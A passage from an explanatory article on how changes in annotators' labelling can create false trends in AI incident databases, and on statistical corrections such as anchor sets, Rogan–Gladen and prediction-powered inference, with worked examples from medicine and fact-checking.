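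Such a rule would require very stable labels. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show warning signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Suppose a regulator set the tolerance at 25% above that level, or 0.0875%. If the company's classifier began to flag two more healthy users in every 10,000, the measured rate would exceed the tolerance even if users' mental health had not changed. A similar drop in flags could hide a real increase.

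The researchers recommend first agreeing on the categories of harm, then monitoring them continuously, and only then setting tolerances. Companies now measure different things. OpenAI counts signs of particular mental health emergencies, while Anthropic has measured conversations that could "disempower" users and found that they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Each company might be able to follow its own trend, but a regulator couldn't apply one tolerance to both.

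### Did the law work?

Evaluating a law requires the most reliable labels because the law may change how incidents are labelled. A reporting duty gives annotators fuller accounts of incidents, so they recognise more of the severe ones. This change begins at the same time as any real effect of the law, so simply comparing the years before and after can't separate the two.

Suppose a law reduces the true share of severe incidents from 10% to 8%. Over the same period, better reports raise sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.8, while specificity stays at 0.95. The observed share is (0.6 × 10%) + (0.05 × 90%) = 10.5% before the law and (0.8 × 8%) + (0.05 × 92%) = 11.0% afterwards. If the total number of incidents is unchanged, the law has prevented a fifth of severe incidents, but their observed share has risen slightly.

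Existing laws do little to help evaluators avoid this mistake. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act sends reports about high-risk systems to national authorities and reports about the riskiest general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office, but doesn't require anyone to combine or publish them. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the results. SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to be made public. Outside researchers may therefore have to judge these laws from news-based databases, where the amount of detail in each report can change just as the law takes effect.

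## How can a trend be protected against labelling error or corrected for it?

If a database keeps only one label per incident, an analyst who finds a rise cannot tell whether the incidents changed or the labelling did. A few hundred extra labels a year can help separate these two causes. Analysts can also use them to correct the figures, although the corrected figures are often less precise than expected.

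### Which extra labels to collect

The basic precaution is to have two annotators independently label a random sample of incidents from every period on the chart. Their labels show how often they agree in each period and whether one is stricter than the other. If the same two people label every sample, a change of staff can't create the trend. Fang and colleagues give similar advice for checking a language model. They say researchers who plan to compare periods should have human-labelled texts from each period and should never use those texts as examples in the model's instructions.

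Double labelling can miss a change that affects both annotators, such as a new guideline that leads them to count near misses as severe. An *anchor set*, a fixed set of incidents that annotators label again in each period, can reveal such a change. Because the incidents stay the same, any change in their labels beyond chance must come from the labelling. This check doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so it is useful even for categories that people dispute.

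In the earlier example of changing error, a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 raised the observed share of severe incidents from 12.5% to 17%. In an anchor set of 200 incidents with the same mix, that fall would add about nine "severe" labels. If 11 labels changed to "severe" and two changed from it, that would be good evidence of a shift, because chance would produce an imbalance that large only about 2% of the time. Two different samples of 200 incidents would be much less informative, because their shares would differ by 4.5 percentage points or more about one time in five even without any shift.

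Human annotators may remember the incidents in an anchor set, so the set should be large and the gaps between sessions should be long. They also need the same versions of the reports they used the first time, since later articles would change the evidence. An anchor set from 2020 would contain few incidents involving AI agents, so a project needs to add new incidents each year while still relabelling the old ones.

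A project that labels with a language model should apply one version of the model, with one set of instructions, to the whole archive. Providers may change or withdraw their models, so the safest choice is a model with public weights, which the project can keep a copy of. Fang and colleagues warn that differences in settings or computing environment can still alter some labels. Running the anchor set through the model regularly would reveal any large change.

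The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for checking its tracker. These would protect the trends best if they included a random sample from every year. The Initiative also suggests that a model could score how relevant each of the seven risk domains is to an incident, instead of choosing one domain. A small change in the model might then alter a fake political video's scores only slightly, whereas now it can move the whole incident to another domain.

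Projects should publish agreement for each category and year, because an average can hide a weak category. *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events*, a study of harm to ambulance patients over time, reports agreement for each of 40 items. Raw agreement was at least 85.6% on every item, but kappa was below 0.41 on four. On one item about harm, the reviewers agreed on 97.2% of 710 records, but kappa was only 0.27. The table also lets readers catch mistakes, such as a kappa of 1 (perfect agreement) for an item on which the reviewers disagreed about four records.

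### Did American hospitals become safer?

Medical researchers have combined several of these precautions. In *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010), Landrigan and colleagues examined whether harm fell after a report on medical errors, *To Err Is Human*, prompted hospitals to improve safety. They sampled 100 admissions per quarter from ten hospitals in North Carolina, from 2002 to 2007. Nurses searched patient records for signs of harm, and two doctors independently reviewed each suspected case. One team of nurses worked inside the hospitals and another came from outside, so the study could compare the two teams' trends.

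The nurses read the admissions in random order. If they had started with 2002 and finished with 2007, a gradual change in their standard would have looked like a change in the hospitals. Because the order was random, a nurse who became stricter during the study would have been stricter about early and late admissions alike. An incident project could also use random order when it relabels its archive, with almost no extra work.

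The internal team found 588 harms in 2,341 admissions, or about 25 per 100. The overall rate of harm fell by an estimated 1% a year in the internal team's reviews and 2% a year in the external team's, but neither fall was statistically significant. The teams differed more on *preventable* harm. The internal team found no significant change, while the external team found a fall of 8% a year that narrowly missed significance. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found that reviewers are less consistent in judging whether a harm was preventable than in judging whether it occurred.

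These precautions guard against a false trend, but they can't make up for a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the internal team's overall rate ran from a fall of 6% a year to a rise of 4%. Over five years, that means anything from a 27% fall to a 22% rise. Wang, Eldridge and Metersky (2014) later studied more than 60,000 patients across the United States and found that harm had fallen between 2005 and 2011 among patients admitted for heart attacks or heart failure.

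### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows an annotator's error rates can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / J

In the running example, sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.9 and J is 0.7. The observed 17% is corrected to (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.7 = 10%, the true share. The next year's 24% is corrected to 20%, so the corrected share doubles, as the true share did, while the observed share rose by only 41%.

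The error rates are hard to measure precisely. To measure a specificity of 0.90 to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 384 incidents known to be outside the category (1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03²). Even then, the corrected figures are very uncertain. If sensitivity is exactly 0.8, the true share in the first year would be 6.0% with a specificity of 0.87 and 13.7% with a specificity of 0.93. The growth factor could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.75.

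*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) gives a medical example. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate study of 221 people with HIV and 32 without it, the test gave one false positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated share of women with HIV to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having tested only 32 people without HIV. If the one false positive had been negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

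*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to labels from language models. It also proposes a way to divide the human labelling between positive and negative items to make the final estimate more precise.

Correcting every year with the same error rates can make a false trend worse. In the example in which specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90, correcting both years with the first year's error rates would give estimates of 10% and 16%, a false rise of 60%, compared with 36% without correction. The analyst would need to measure the error rates again in the second year to find that the true prevalence had not changed.

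*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data, comparing two AI models instead of two years. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but a third model's grading made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates changed the estimated difference to −33 points, with a confidence interval well below zero. The grader had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's.

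Fiedler recommends publishing J for each group and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a safe comparison. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still showed a gap of 6 to 9 points between two models that were almost equally accurate.

### Correcting with a random human-labelled sample

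*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a model's total without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a model's labels for all the items and human labels for a random sample. The sample shows how far the model's share is from the human one, and the analyst subtracts that difference from the model's share among the remaining items:

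corrected share = model's share in the rest − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents in a year. A model labels all of them, and people label a random sample of 200. In the sample, the model labels 34 incidents severe (17%) and people label 20 severe (10%), a difference of 7 percentage points. The model also labels 17% of the other 800 severe, so subtracting the 7 points gives a corrected share of 10%.

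The method works whatever mistakes the model makes, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are the standard. If people label a new sample every year, it also accounts for changes in the model's error rates. But the correction adds uncertainty, so it improves on the 200 human labels alone only if the differences between model and human labels vary less than the human labels do.

In the running example, the model's errors vary more than the human labels do, because the model's label is wrong on 11% of incidents, while only 10% of incidents are severe. The human labels alone give an estimate of 10% with a 95% margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Adding the model's 800 labels with the basic correction widens the margin to 5.2 points.

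Tuned versions avoid this by giving the model less weight:

corrected share = human share in the sample + weight × (model's share in the rest − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 applies the basic correction in full, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.36. If the model labelled 19% of the sample severe but only 17% of the rest, the sample probably contained slightly too many severe incidents. The analyst would then lower the human figure by 0.36 times the 2-point difference, or about 0.7 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that an appropriate weight makes the result at least as precise as the human labels alone.

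Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method. Applied to the running example, they lead to these results:

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels for all 1,000 incidents, uncorrected | 17% | 2.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 200 human labels | 10% | 7.2 |
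| Basic prediction-powered inference | 10% | 5.2 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 10% | 4.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 10% | 3.6 |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin, but it is 7 points too high. Tuning makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 267 would be on their own. Even an unlimited number of model labels could only raise that to about 290, because the model isn't accurate enough. With 200 human labels in each year, the tuned method would detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, with a margin of about 5.8 points on the rise, but would have little chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this kind of planning.

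Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, using human labels for a random tenth of the data. Uncorrected estimates from a language model were sometimes so biased that their confidence intervals never contained the true figure in 1,000 repetitions. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them nearly useless. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true figure about as often as they should.

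*Design-based supervised learning*, which Naoki Egami and colleagues developed for social science, uses the same idea to correct individual labels. Each incident starts with the model's label, written as 1 for severe and 0 for not severe. If a person has checked the incident, the analyst adds the human label minus the model label, divided by the probability that the incident would be checked. With a one-in-five chance of a check, a false alarm becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2, or −4. That value is meaningless for one incident, but on average it cancels the four similar false alarms that nobody checked, which each still count as 1. The analyst can then use the corrected labels in a statistical model of the trend.

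The analyst can give some incidents a higher chance of being checked by people than others, as long as each incident's chance is known. In the running example, drawing half of the 200 incidents from those that the model labelled severe could reduce the tuned method's margin from 3.6 points to about 3.2.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

A *latent class model* estimates the annotators' error rates and the true share together, without needing any items whose correct label is known. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used version in 1979. It typically starts with a rough guess at each item's true category, such as the majority's label, and estimates each annotator's error rates from those guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

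The method needs at least three annotators. With a yes/no label, three annotators provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the true share).

The calculation assumes that every item has one true category, that annotators generally do better than chance, and that they make their mistakes independently. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions for incident labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents are severe, and three annotators each find 80% of them. All three also count the same 50 near misses as severe, and each independently mislabels 5% of the remaining incidents as severe. The model would estimate the true share at about 14% instead of 10%, because shared mistakes count as evidence that the label is right. If the annotators had begun counting near misses as severe only in the second year, the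 model would reproduce the false rise in the labels.

Using several language models as annotators wouldn't solve this problem. In Kohli's test, nine models made such similar mistakes that they were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Fact-checkers and misinformation

*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to labels from professional fact-checkers. It covers posts in French, Polish, Slovak and Spanish from six platforms in March and April 2025. For each language, a junior fact-checker labelled about 3,000 posts, and a senior one independently labelled a random fifth of them. The two then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels.

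The researchers counted how often each junior label changed after this review. They then simulated the same pattern of changes 500 times for the posts that only the junior had labelled. The table gives the share of misinformation among posts that the fact-checkers classed as misinformation, credible or unverifiable, and the width of its 95% interval in percentage points.

| Language | Share before correction | Share corrected for fact-checkers' errors | Interval width before correction | Width after correction | Width when also allowing for choice of keywords |
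|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 17.5% | 19.7% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| Polish | 6.0% | 6.7% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Slovak | 7.6% | 8.2% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| Spanish | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Correcting for the fact-checkers' errors raised three of the four estimates. The French figure rose by 2.2 points, more than the original estimate's margin of error. The effect was larger for some platforms. For example, the estimate for French posts on Facebook rose from 16.0% to 21.3%. If a project had published junior labels one year and reviewed labels the next, its French chart would have shown a 13% increase in misinformation from the same posts.

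The intervals became narrower after this correction, which is misleading. The simulation treats the table of changed labels as exact, although it comes from only about 600 posts per language. It also leaves out the ordinary sampling error in the original interval. For Polish posts on Facebook, the corrected interval runs from 9.0% to 9.0%, as if there were no uncertainty. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that disagreement mainly shifts the estimates and adds little to the width of the intervals. The shifts are well supported, but the method would have made the added width look small whatever its true size.

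The intervals became much wider when the researchers also allowed for the choice of keywords used to find the posts. An incident database has a similar problem when its editors change where they search.

### When there is no agreed standard

Every correction described here assumes that each incident has a true category. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs incidents whose true category is known, and prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct. Latent class models make the same assumption but can be fitted without knowing any incident's true category. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the label that two fact-checkers had agreed on as their reference standard.

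A correction is therefore only as stable as the reference labels it relies on. Suppose one expert would call 10% of a year's incidents severe and another would call 15% severe. Prediction-powered inference would move the model's estimate towards 10% or 15%, depending on which expert labelled the sample. If the first expert labelled one year's sample and the second labelled the next, the corrected chart would show a 50% rise even if the incidents were identical. The experts who supply the reference labels need an anchor set as much as other annotators do.

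If a category has no reference standard that everyone would accept, analysts can report a range instead of a single corrected figure. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates and excluding combinations that could not have produced the observed share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly places limits on a model's error rates when estimating how often a system fails.

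In the running example, suppose sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 in either year, and specificity anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92. The observed 17% would then correspond to a true share between 6.8% and 13.4%, and the observed 24% to one between 16.4% and 23.9%. These ranges don't overlap, so changes in labelling within those limits can't explain the rise. If specificity could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, the ranges would be 2.9% to 17.1% and 12.9% to 27.1%, which overlap, so the direction of the trend would be uncertain.

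A simpler way to show a range, which doesn't require error rates, is to plot one line for incidents that *every* annotator called severe and another for those that *at least one* did. If both lines rise by similar proportions, the trend probably doesn't depend on how annotators treat the disputed cases. The number of annotators has to stay the same, because adding annotators tends to raise the upper line and lower the other.

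When raters disagree because of their experience or values, a project can chart each group's labels separately. In the earlier example of the 1,000 chatbot replies, this would have shown two flat lines, at 20% and 10%, instead of a false rise. A project that needs a single figure can average the groups with the same weights every year. Either way, it has to record who the raters are and recruit enough of them from each group, which makes labelling more expensive.

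Analysts can also count facts that need less judgement, such as deaths, hospital admissions, money lost or people affected. When British police forces changed how they recorded road injuries, the number of serious injuries became hard to compare between years, but the number of deaths did not. For AI incidents, someone still has to decide whether the system contributed to the death or loss, and press reports often leave out the figures. One large theft can dominate a year's total losses, so it helps to also chart the number of incidents with losses above a fixed sum. Discrimination and breaches of privacy often have no comparable figure, so trends in those harms will still depend on annotators' judgement.
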